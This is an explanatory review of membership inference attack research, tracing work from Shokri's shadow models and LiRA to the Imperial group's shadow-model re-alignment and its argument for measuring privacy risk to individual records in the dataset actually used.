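# Imperial College's Computational Privacy Group on measuring membership inference risk for individual records

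## Membership inference and how its risk was measured before 2023

A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing whether a given record was in a machine learning model's training data. Researchers measure privacy by running such attacks on a model and using the attacks' success to estimate what the model leaks about the people in its data.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye's research group at Imperial College London studies how to measure the risk to one particular record, a narrower problem within this field. The group was called the Computational Privacy Group until 17 November 2025, when it became the AI Security and Privacy Lab. Its members mainly study attacks on systems ranging from synthetic data to large language models.

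### Why membership can be sensitive

Membership inference can reveal something new about a person even though the attacker usually holds that person's record already. Suppose a hospital trains a model to set drug doses, using only the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who can establish that a colleague's record was in the training data then knows that the colleague has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave an example of this kind in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They also attacked models trained on hospital discharge records from Texas and guessed membership correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

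Shokri and colleagues distinguished membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. A medical model may reveal that a visible trait is associated with a genetic predisposition. That finding applies to everyone with the trait, including people who are not in the training data, and a useful model cannot avoid producing such findings. Membership inference concerns only the extra risk a person takes on by being in the training data.

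### From DNA mixtures to shadow models

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to know whether a given person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. They examined hundreds of thousands of positions at which human genomes commonly vary. At each position they compared how common a variant was in the person (0, 0.5 or 1), in the mixture, and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

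D = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|

If the person has two copies of the variant, the reference frequency is 0.500 and the mixture's is 0.501, then D is 0.001. A shift that small means nothing at a single position, but a person's presence shifts the mixture towards their own genome at every position, and a statistical test over all positions detects the combined effect. The method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. A genetic study could therefore expose its participants by publishing only average frequencies.

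Shokri and colleagues extended membership inference to machine learning models. They studied black-box access, where an attacker can only query the model and read its answers, which they considered the hardest setting for an attacker. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's architecture and weights. *SoK*, a survey of privacy definitions by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), gives the example of white-box access to a model that runs on customers' own devices.

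They had the attacker train "shadow models" on known data to learn how a model behaves differently on records it was trained on than on other records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 retail records, and 74% against models that Amazon's had trained on the same number.

Later researchers aimed the same technique at one record at a time. The Imperial group did so in 2023, when Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, attacked generators of synthetic data. These are models that learn from real records and produce artificial ones for publication. The attack on a single target record runs as follows:

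1. The attacker samples many datasets from data that resemble the target model's training data. Meeus and colleagues used 4,000 datasets of 999 records each.
2. The attacker adds the target record to half of the datasets and some other random record to the rest, then trains one shadow model on each.
3. The attacker turns each shadow model's behaviour into a list of numbers, or features. For a classifier these could be the probabilities it assigns to the target record's possible labels. For synthetic data, Meeus and colleagues counted how many artificial records matched the target on randomly chosen sets of attributes.
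4. The attacker trains a meta-classifier on these lists. This is a classifier that outputs "member" or "non-member", and it can learn because the attacker knows which shadow models had the target record.
5. The attacker extracts the same features from the target model, or from the data it produced, and feeds them to the meta-classifier.

The counts in step 3 help reveal membership because a generator that preserves the statistics of its training data will, on average, produce slightly more records resembling the target when the target was in that data. To measure how well the attack works, an evaluator repeats step 5 on new models, knowing which ones had the target in their training data. Meeus and colleagues used 200 such models per record.

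### LiRA and the choice of a score

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, kept the shadow models and replaced the meta-classifier with a statistical test. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, starts from the probability p that a model assigns to the record's correct label. It rescales p as φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one normal curve to the shadow models that had the target record and another to those that did not, then asks which curve better explains the value φ* observed on the target model:

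Λ = N(φ*; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ*; μ_out, σ²_out)

A high ratio points to membership. Some photographs are so easy to classify that any model will be confident about them, whether or not they were in its training data. An attack based only on confidence mistakes them for members. LiRA accounts for this because both curves belong to the same record. The method also saves computation, since the same shadow models can be used for every record in a dataset if each record appears in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most experiments.

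Carlini and colleagues also objected to measuring attacks by accuracy or AUC, as many earlier papers had. The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They proposed instead the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly labels very few non-members as members. The choice of measure can considerably change how attacks compare. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, LiRA had a balanced accuracy of 63.8% and the older attack of Shokri and colleagues 59.6%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members and the older attack 0.3%.

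A small calculation shows what the AUC can hide. Take 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attack that identifies 10 of the members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

An auditor who saw only this figure would conclude that the model leaks almost nothing. But if the attack is allowed one false positive among the 1,000 non-members, it identifies all 10 fully exposed members and, by luck, about one more. That is 1.1% of members, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing.

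Adding well-protected people to the training data lowers even the better score. If 9,000 of them join, the ten certain catches fall from 1% of members to 0.1%, though none of the ten is any safer. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) made this objection in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* and supported it with 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA caught 4% of members when they pooled all the images, but when they scored each image separately, it caught the most exposed one 99.9% of the time.

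LiRA is still the usual benchmark. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) write that it is widely regarded as the state of the art for attackers with enough shadow models. However, they found it markedly weaker against models whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely).

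### Outliers, and why risk is relative

The most exposed images in Aerni and colleagues' experiment were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people with the label "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A model trained without one ordinary picture of a boat can still learn the same thing from hundreds of others, but if the boat on land is removed, the model's answer for that picture may change completely, and attackers look for that difference. Patients differ in the same way. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on medical models could be nearly perfect for some patients.

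Deleting outliers from the training data reduces the risk less than expected, because other records then become more exposed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by exposure, removed the top 5,000 and trained new models on the rest. Before the removal, LiRA caught 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 images that were to stay. The removal should therefore have cut the risk about fifteenfold, but after retraining, the attack caught 0.6% of those same images.

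Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including noise and the smaller size of the dataset. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical rankings, and removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as strong as before. Their experiments suggest instead that some unremarkable records become outliers once the more extreme ones are removed. If so, a record's exposure depends partly on which other records are in the dataset. An audit can then go out of date when other people withdraw their data, and a person who asks for deletion may unknowingly raise the risk for someone else.

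In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 6 hours of computing to attack one record, so auditing even 1,000 records could take 250 days. Evaluators therefore tested only a few records, which they chose by rules of thumb. For example, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) showed in *Synthetic Data* that synthetic data leaves outliers open to attack by testing ten records, five chosen at random and five with a rare attribute value.

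Meeus and colleagues proposed to rank records by their average distance to their nearest neighbours:

V(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, x_k)]

Here x₁ to x_k are the k records most similar to x, and d is a distance based on the cosine similarity of their attributes. The authors used k = 5 and found that other values made little difference. They then attacked ten records chosen by each selection method. The table gives the mean AUC for two census datasets, one British and one American (Adult), and two generators, Synthpop and BayNet.

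| Selection method | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
| Rare attribute value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

The distance score outperformed the best alternative by 7.2 percentage points on average. An auditor who tested ten random people would have judged the BayNet generator nearly safe, even though ten people with isolated records in the same census were highly vulnerable to membership inference.

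The distance score is only a shortcut for finding vulnerable records. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) reports an attack on all 1,000 records of one Adult dataset with BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200. Selecting 100 records by the distance score worked better than selecting them at random, but it missed a significant share of the vulnerable records.

### Differential privacy and measured attacks

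Differential privacy starts from the other end, with a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a procedure's outputs. A randomised procedure Φ is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

P[Φ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[Φ(D′) ∈ S].

Let S be the set of outputs for which an attacker answers "member". The attacker's true positive rate then cannot exceed e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is at most 0.27%. With ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the guarantee barely limits the attacker.

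This limit covers every attack, record and dataset, including combinations that nobody would meet in practice, whereas a measurement covers only what the evaluator tried. A low score may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the attack was poor. But the limit can allow for far more leakage than any known attack achieves. Aerni and colleagues trained models with DP-SGD, the standard differentially private method, but with too little noise for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. These models still withstood attack better than models with any of five rival defences that came without guarantees. Strong guarantees usually reduce accuracy, so developers often do without them, which makes measurement important.

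### Two kinds of averaging

Every measured score is an average over repeated trials, and its meaning depends on what changes from one trial to the next. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes these trials as a family of games in which a challenger trains a model and an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data.

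| Held fixed | Changes between trials | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Record, dataset, training randomness | The training method on average |
| Dataset and trained model | Record | One model, averaged over records |
| Record | Rest of the dataset, training randomness | One record, averaged over datasets |
| Record and dataset | Training randomness | One record in one dataset |

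Averaging over records combines the risks of exposed people with those of safe ones, and Aerni and colleagues object to this. Scoring each record separately fixes the problem. Averaging over datasets is harder to notice, because the result already looks like an individual's risk. For example, a record might have close neighbours in half of the datasets an evaluator could draw, where an attack is right 50% of the time, and none in the other half, where it is right 90% of the time. The 70% average is wrong for both halves, and the model a hospital releases comes from only one dataset.

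*Achilles' Heels* used this type of evaluation. Meeus and colleagues chose isolated records based on their neighbours in the full census file, but measured each record's risk over 200 random datasets of 1,000 people, where its neighbours were different every time. Ye and colleagues had already described the alternative, which fixes both the record and the dataset, and noted that it was widely used to audit differentially private algorithms. The Imperial group later argued that it is also the right way to measure dataset-specific risk, the risk to a record when the rest of its real training set is held fixed.

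## 2023–2024: correcting shadow models when the attacker has the weights

A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, so evaluators want to run the strongest attack that is realistic. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its internal layers' outputs as well as its final answers, but for years this extra information often did not improve attacks. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) reported that the obvious extension of black-box attacks, to the outputs of a network's internal layers, "is ineffective".

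*Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, Jones and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation and a partial remedy. Shadow models learn much the same features as the target model but hold them in different positions, which the researchers call misalignment. As a result, a pattern that an attacker finds inside the shadow models does not carry over to the target. Ana-Maria Cretu, of the Swiss university EPFL, wrote the paper with de Montjoye at Imperial, Daniel Jones at Microsoft's M365 Research and Shruti Tople at Microsoft's Azure Research.

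*Re-aligning Shadow Models can Improve White-box Membership Inference Attacks* (Cretu et al., 2023), the first version of the paper, from June 2023, called misalignment "a key reason" for the failure of white-box attacks. The published version, under a different title, calls it "a potential reason", which fits the results better.

### Why neurons have no fixed order

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

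f(x) = 2·relu(3x) + 5·relu(−x)

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the hidden neurons have activations (3, 0), and the output is 6. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only reorders the two terms of the sum. This leaves f unchanged for every x, but the activations at x = 1 become (0, 3).

A meta-classifier that learned to detect a high first number from the first network will miss that signal in the second. A layer of 500 neurons can be ordered in more than 10^1,100 ways. A change to the weights that preserves the network's function, such as this swap, is called a symmetry. Another symmetry is to double the 3 and halve the 2, which preserves f but raises the first activation from 3 to 6. Cretu and colleagues count a shadow model as misaligned if some symmetry would bring its weights closer to the target's.

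The output layer does not have this problem, because its first neuron always scores the first class, its second neuron the second class, and so on. This is why shadow models work well for black-box attacks, which use only the outputs.

### What causes misalignment

Two training runs can differ in their starting weights, the order of the data, which neurons dropout randomly switches off during training, and the data itself. Cretu and colleagues varied these one at a time. They trained small networks, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images. They then measured the Euclidean distance between each layer's weights in the shadow model and in the target model. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the target model's own neurons and measured how far the weights moved.

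| What differs from the target model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order of neurons (random shuffle) | 11.81 | 16.58 | 31.87 | 12.80 |
| Weight initialisation | 12.09 | 16.24 | 30.46 | 12.54 |
| Batch order | 3.42 | 8.88 | 21.51 | 6.62 |
| Dropout | 3.52 | 8.72 | 21.25 | 6.47 |
| Training data (no overlap) | 5.11 | 11.21 | 24.24 | 7.56 |
| Everything except initialisation | 5.17 | 11.46 | 24.92 | 7.55 |
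| Everything | 12.44 | 16.56 | 30.98 | 12.87 |

Two models trained from different initialisations are as misaligned as if the neurons in one had been randomly shuffled. When the models share an initialisation but differ in everything else, including having no training images in common, the misalignment in the first layer is less than half as large. The random starting weights seem to determine which neuron learns which feature.

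The pattern is weaker in fully connected networks. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the first-layer distance was 56.30 with a different initialisation and 47.61 with only a different batch order. Training shadow models on the wrong population made little difference to misalignment. When the target model had learned to detect smiles only from older faces, shadow models trained on faces of all ages were no more misaligned than one trained on older faces.

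These results matter for developers who publish starting weights. Many developers fine-tune a public model on private data. An attacker can start shadow models from the same public weights and avoid most of the misalignment.

### Putting the neurons back in order

Other attackers have to repair the shadow models after training. Cretu and colleagues took methods that researchers had developed for merging several networks into one. The target model stays as it is, and for each layer the attacker looks for the reordering π of the shadow model's neurons that maximises the total similarity

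sim(s_π(1), t_1) + sim(s_π(2), t_2) + … + sim(s_π(D), t_D),

where t_1 to t_D are the target's neurons in that layer and s_1 to s_D the shadow model's. Similarity can be the negative distance between two neurons' weights, the negative distance between their activations on 500 records, or the correlation between those activations.

Suppose the target is the toy network above, with input weights 3 and −1, and a shadow model has learned input weights −0.9 and 3.2. In this order, the paired neurons are 3.9 and 4.2 apart, for a total similarity of −8.1. Swapping the shadow model's neurons reduces the distances to 0.2 and 0.1 and raises the total similarity to −0.3, so the attacker keeps the swap. For large layers, the attacker uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every order.

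In bottom-up re-alignment, the attacker starts at the input, matches each layer's neurons by their incoming weights, and reorders the rows of that layer's weight matrix. The attacker then reorders the columns of the next layer's matrix to match, so that each neuron keeps its connections. Top-down re-alignment starts at the output and uses outgoing weights. Neither version changes the function the shadow model computes, so re-alignment cannot affect a black-box attack.

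Re-alignment worked best near the end of the network where matching began. Bottom-up matching cut the first layer's distance from 12.44 to 8.87, and top-down matching cut the fourth layer's from 12.87 to 5.71. The third layer's distance fell only from 30.98 to 29.35 at best. That layer has about 625,000 weights and sits in the middle of the network, where matching errors carry over from adjacent layers. Weight distance may understate the improvement, however. The average correlation between third-layer activations in the two models rose from 0.01 to 0.20, about the same as the 0.18 for shadow models that shared only the target's initialisation.

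Sorting neurons by the sum of their incoming weights, a method Ganju and colleagues had proposed for a different attack, takes less computation. It barely reduced the distances, perhaps because very different neurons can have similar sums.

### How much the attacks improved

Cretu and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge. The "auditor" already knows the membership of some records and trains the meta-classifier on the target model itself, so misalignment cannot arise. Another attacker trains shadow models from the target's initial weights. The "classical adversary" knows none of the target's random seeds. For most experiments, they trained ten target models and ten shadow models.

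The attacks used activations, gradients or both. A gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to reduce its error on the record. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 for the small network and for VGG16, a larger standard network. The last column gives the best result among the re-alignment methods.

| Features | Auditor | Same initialisation | Classical | Classical, re-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
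| Small network, second-to-last layer activations | 0.805 | 0.750 | 0.509 | 0.813 |
| Small network, last layer gradients | 0.837 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.834 |
| Small network, first layer gradients | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.768 | 0.796 |
| VGG16, second-to-last layer activations | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.525 | 0.672 |
| VGG16, third-to-last layer activations | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.501 | 0.673 |
| VGG16, last layer gradients | 0.655 | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.647 |

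The activation results are the strongest evidence for the misalignment account. The internal layers held information about membership, since the auditor could use it, but the classical adversary did no better than guessing. Reordering the neurons closed almost all of that gap. On the small network, the re-aligned attack scored slightly higher than the auditor's, though the difference is within the margin of error and the re-aligned attack's meta-classifier had more training data.

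Top-down matching did much better than bottom-up matching on the small network's activations, reaching 0.813 compared with 0.581. A top-down search starts at the output, whose order is fixed, so it has had little chance to go wrong by the time it reaches the second-to-last layer.

Gradients were less affected because their overall size tends to differ between members and non-members, and a meta-classifier can detect size regardless of neuron order.

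Cretu and colleagues also added a new feature, which they call input activations, to the attack. A network's score for the correct class is the sum of contributions from the neurons in the previous layer, plus a constant. The black-box attacker sees only the effect of the total. Contributions of 4 and 1 give the same total as 2 and 3, but the white-box attacker can tell the two cases apart. In the auditor setting on the small network, the AUC was 0.816 with outputs alone, 0.839 with gradients added, and 0.860 with input activations as well. Input activations improved the attack on all five combinations of model and dataset they tried.

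These contributions come from internal neurons, so they also depend on alignment. Used alone, they gave an AUC of 0.726 without re-alignment and 0.805 with it. Leino and Fredrikson had earlier tried to avoid misalignment by copying the target's lower layers into each comparison model and training only the rest. Cretu and colleagues' version of that attack, limited to the last layer, reached an AUC of 0.708.

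An attacker would normally combine all the features. The gain from re-alignment is then much smaller, as these AUCs for last-layer features show.

| Dataset and model | Black-box | White-box, not re-aligned | White-box, re-aligned | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.630 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.878 | 0.912 |
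| Purchase100 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.585 | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

Re-alignment clearly helped only on the small CIFAR-10 network. On Tiny-ImageNet, white-box access raised the AUC by about ten points, but almost all of that gain came without re-alignment. On Texas100, the scores varied so much between runs that the apparent gain could be noise. Still, re-alignment takes little compute, and Cretu and colleagues report no case where it made an attack worse, so an evaluator loses little by including it.

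On the small network, re-alignment helps more at a low false positive rate. With 1% of non-members wrongly labelled as members, the attack caught 12.3% of members with re-alignment and 7.8% without it, while the black-box attack caught 7.2%. The "4.5%" improvement given in the abstract is the 4.5 percentage point difference between 12.3% and 7.8%, a relative increase of more than half.

The attack applies a single meta-classifier to every record, and all of these scores pool its results across records. The paper therefore strengthens the attack but does not measure each record's risk. Cretu and colleagues suggested combining re-alignment with attacks that set a separate decision rule for each record, as LiRA does, and expected this to increase the risk further.

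The experiments do not show that a white-box attack beats the best black-box one. LiRA works best with hundreds of shadow models, but the team could train only ten, and with those it did no better than the older black-box attack. The target models were also badly overfitted. The small network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 67.5% of new ones. When the team trained VGG16 with stronger regularisation and stopped early, test accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.4% and the model leaked little. The weights then gave the attacker almost no advantage, with an AUC of 0.535 for the auditor's white-box attack and 0.531 for the black-box attack.

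### Whether weights reveal more than the loss

This line of work also faces a theoretical objection. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain assumptions, the best attack needs only the model's loss on the target record, meaning its error on the correct label. A black-box attacker who sees the model's probabilities can compute this loss. If the assumptions hold, white-box attacks can never beat the best black-box attack, however well the attacker aligns the shadow models.

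The proof treats training as a random draw of weights θ, in which weights with a lower total loss on the training records z_1 to z_n are more likely:

P(θ | z_1, …, z_n) ∝ exp(−[ℓ(θ, z_1) + … + ℓ(θ, z_n)] / T)

T controls how random the training is. Now compare how likely the observed weights are with and without the target record z in the training data. The terms for all other records are the same in both cases and cancel out, which leaves

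log-ratio = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T,

where τ(z) is roughly the record's typical loss under models that never saw it. A loss well below τ(z) points to membership. The weights matter only through ℓ(θ, z), so looking at them directly adds nothing.

Cretu and colleagues replied that this contradicts experiments in which white-box attacks beat black-box ones, some by more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and that researchers still need to establish when the assumptions hold. The reply has some merit, but such experiments cannot refute the theorem. It concerns the best possible black-box attack, with τ(z) known exactly, so a white-box attack can beat an imperfect black-box one without contradicting it.

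Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, challenged the assumption itself. Under the formula above, any two sets of weights with the same total training loss are equally likely. Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of fairly large steps on small batches of data, and this does not produce such a distribution. Suri and colleagues derived a different one, in which the best attack also depends on

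- ‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(w, z)‖², the size of the shift in the weights w that the record would cause, and
- (H⁻¹∇L₀(w)) · (H⁻¹∇ℓ(w, z)), the extent to which that shift points the same way as the pull of the other training records.

∇ denotes a gradient, L₀ is the loss on the other records, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. An attacker cannot compute these quantities from the loss alone. The attack that Suri and colleagues built from them uses no shadow models, so misalignment does not affect it.

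On Purchase100, their attack had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified 7.5% of members, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. On a handwritten-digit task, LiRA had the higher AUC, 0.568 compared with 0.542. The networks were tiny because inverting H takes a lot of computation. The attacker must also know every other record in the training data, and the attack performs much worse without this knowledge. To check whether this knowledge explained the result, Suri and colleagues also gave it to a black-box attack on a smaller version of Purchase100. The black-box attack had an AUC of 0.737, and theirs had 0.791.

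Their theory assumes that removing one record hardly changes the loss surface around the final weights. They expect this to be true unless the record is an outlier, which limits the theory's use for protecting individuals because outliers are the records most at risk. They also acknowledge that they do not know how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one. Their result removes the theoretical reason for ignoring weights, but it does not establish that using them helps much.

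Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on what else the attacker knows. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory that a trained network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from its training records. The attacker takes a large pool of candidate records, finds the coefficients that best reproduce the network's weights, and labels the records with large coefficients as members. The paper compares this attack with LiRA on CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

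When the attacker knew the training settings, the data distribution and the share of members in the pool, LiRA caught 7.59% of members and the weight-based attack caught 3.67%. LiRA still caught more when the attacker lacked any one of the three. When the attacker lacked all three, LiRA caught 2.27% and the weight-based attack caught 5.32%. The comparison favours the weight-based attack in one respect, since that attack works best when the candidate pool contains most or all of the training set.

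Black-box researchers have a different way to deal with shadow models that don't resemble the target closely enough. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a few models to copy the target's behaviour. They report better results than existing attacks with less than 5% of the computation.

Some recent white-box comparisons may still suffer from misalignment. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) tested an attack based on Cretu and colleagues' input activations. They used five shadow models and describe no re-alignment step. The attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.495 to 0.560 across four architectures. Misalignment would produce such low scores, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because rival attacks that use no shadow models scored only 0.503 to 0.586 on the same networks. The paper's own white-box attack scored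 0.885 on one architecture and 0.530 on another.

For language models, the advantage of access to a model's internals is also in doubt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that matches or beats leading white-box attacks, even though it uses only the text a model produces.

Researchers still disagree about whether access to a model's internals makes membership inference more effective. In March 2026, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* still relied on the 2019 theorem to justify studying only black-box attacks, which it describes as "nearly as effective". A survey from the same month, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, argues instead that stronger inference becomes possible once an attacker can observe gradients, weights or activations.

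## 2024–2025: measuring a record's risk in the dataset actually used

Even with a strong attack, an evaluator can misjudge the risk to one person, because the attack's score also depends on the models used to test it. In *Lost in the Averages* (2024), Florent Guépin, Nataša Krčo, Matthieu Meeus and de Montjoye argued that researchers had been using the wrong models. Researchers usually trained each test model on a different random dataset, although the model a hospital releases is trained on only one. *Lost in the Averages* proposed testing the attack on models trained on the real dataset instead.

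The group revised the paper in 2025 with Bogdan Kulynych of Lausanne University Hospital. Krčo, Guépin and colleagues (2025) presented the new version, subtitled *Reassessing Record-Specific Privacy Risk Evaluation*, at a workshop in Toulouse that September. The revision replaces the 2024 version's theoretical argument with a better one.

### Two ways to score one record

Both procedures use the same attack. The evaluator trains it for one target record, using shadow models built from data that does not overlap with the evaluation data. The procedures differ only in the evaluation models.

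To measure dataset-averaged risk, which the 2024 paper calls the "average setup", the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw a random dataset that contains the target record from a large pool, and another that does not. Both are the same size as the real dataset.
2. Train one model on each, with fresh random seeds.
3. Run the attack on both models and keep its scores.
4. Repeat with new datasets, then compute the AUC over all the models.

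To measure dataset-specific risk, the "specific setup", the evaluator keeps the real dataset throughout:

1. Take the real dataset, which contains the target record, and make a copy in which a random record from the rest of the pool replaces the target.
2. Train one model on each, with fresh random seeds.
3. Run the attack on both models and keep its scores.
4. Repeat with new seeds and a new replacement record, then compute the AUC.

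Guépin and colleagues counted a record as high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8. They summarised the disagreement between the two measures as a miss rate:

miss rate = (records above 0.8 by the specific measure but not by the averaged one) / (records above 0.8 by the specific measure)

Take a record with an AUC of 0.90 in the real dataset, where it has no close neighbours, and 0.55 in each of nine other datasets. A plain average over the ten is

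(0.90 + 9 × 0.55) / 10 = 0.585.

An auditor who used the averaged measure would rate this record low-risk, and it would count as a miss.

### How often the measures disagree

Guépin and colleagues attacked the two synthetic data generators with a method that counts matching synthetic records. They used LiRA to attack the two classifiers, a ResNet image model and a small neural network that predicts income from the Adult census data. The table gives the 2024 results. Its last column is the root mean squared difference between the two AUCs, a measure of the typical gap between them.

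| Dataset and model | Records in training set | Evaluation models | Miss rate by AUC | Miss rate by true positive rate | Typical gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Synthpop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Adult, BayNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| UK census, Synthpop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| UK census, BayNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
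| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10,000 | 256 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Adult, neural network | 2,000 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The 2025 version changes two of these figures. The miss rate for the UK census with BayNet rises to 0.75, and the typical gap for the UK census with Synthpop falls to 0.11.

For the true positive rate, the team set the high-risk threshold at 0.6 and allowed a false positive rate of 10%, or 30% for the Adult network. That is far looser than the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues used. With 500 non-member models, the team could not have used a rate that low, since a single false positive is already 0.2%.

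The clearest result is for Adult with Synthpop, where the team scored all 1,000 records. The two AUCs differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records, and by as much as 0.26.

The miss rates are harder to interpret because neither version reports how many high-risk records they are based on. For the UK census, the 2024 team scored only 100 records. A miss rate of 0.67 could mean two missed records out of three, and the revised 0.75 could mean three out of four. The 1.0 for the Adult network could come from a single record. A rate of 0.94 is more reliable because it requires at least 16 high-risk records.

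Random error could also inflate the miss rate. Some records will pass the 0.8 threshold on the specific measure by chance, and chance is unlikely to raise their averaged score as much. Guépin and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times for ten Adult records with Synthpop, and the standard deviation of the AUC was about 0.01 with 1,000 evaluation models. For the Adult network, it was 0.02 with 500 models. Errors this small cannot explain gaps of 0.1 or more, but they can push a record across a threshold. Similarly, Jebreel and colleagues found that the set of records above a LiRA threshold changed considerably between runs, while the ranking of records was steadier.

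The correlation between the two AUCs, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.88 for CIFAR-10, 0.85 for BayNet on both datasets, and 0.65 for Adult with Synthpop. The averaged measure therefore ranks records fairly well in some settings, even where it misses many records above 0.8.

The miss rate also leaves out false alarms (records that only the averaged measure rates high-risk), and neither version reports them. They are probably rare at a threshold of 0.8, because averaged scores vary less from record to record. In a sample of 500 Adult records with Synthpop, averaged scores had a standard deviation of 0.060, compared with 0.092 for specific scores. But the mean AUC was practically the same, at 0.600 and 0.601, so the averaged measure must overstate the risk of some records by about as much in total as it understates the risk of others.

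### Whether the usual score is an average

The 2024 paper supported its central claim with a theorem about correlation. Suppose each record i has an averaged risk μ_i, and its specific risk X_i varies around that value from dataset to dataset. Theorem 1 states that

E[ρ(X, μ)] = √(V(μ) / V(X)),

where ρ is the correlation across records and V the variance across records. If the usual score is an average, the correlation between the two measures should equal the ratio of their standard deviations. For Adult with Synthpop, the correlation was 0.65 and the ratio 0.63. Over all twelve combinations of dataset, model and metric, the two numbers never differed by more than 0.15.

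This is weak evidence. Dividing the correlation by the ratio gives

ρ / √(V(μ) / V(X)) = cov(X, μ) / V(μ),

which is the slope of the straight line that best predicts specific risk from averaged risk. The theorem therefore predicts a slope of 1, and the published figures give slopes between 0.81 and 1.13. A slope of 1 means that if one record's averaged AUC is 0.1 higher than another's, its specific AUC will also tend to be 0.1 higher. Averaging would produce this pattern, but so would any other well-calibrated predictor of specific risk. The check also uses only one real dataset per experiment, so it never compares the averaged score with an actual average over datasets.

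The proof also has a gap. It treats V(X) as a fixed number when taking the expected value, although V(X) depends on the random values in X. With many records, V(X) hardly varies, so the formula is still a good approximation.

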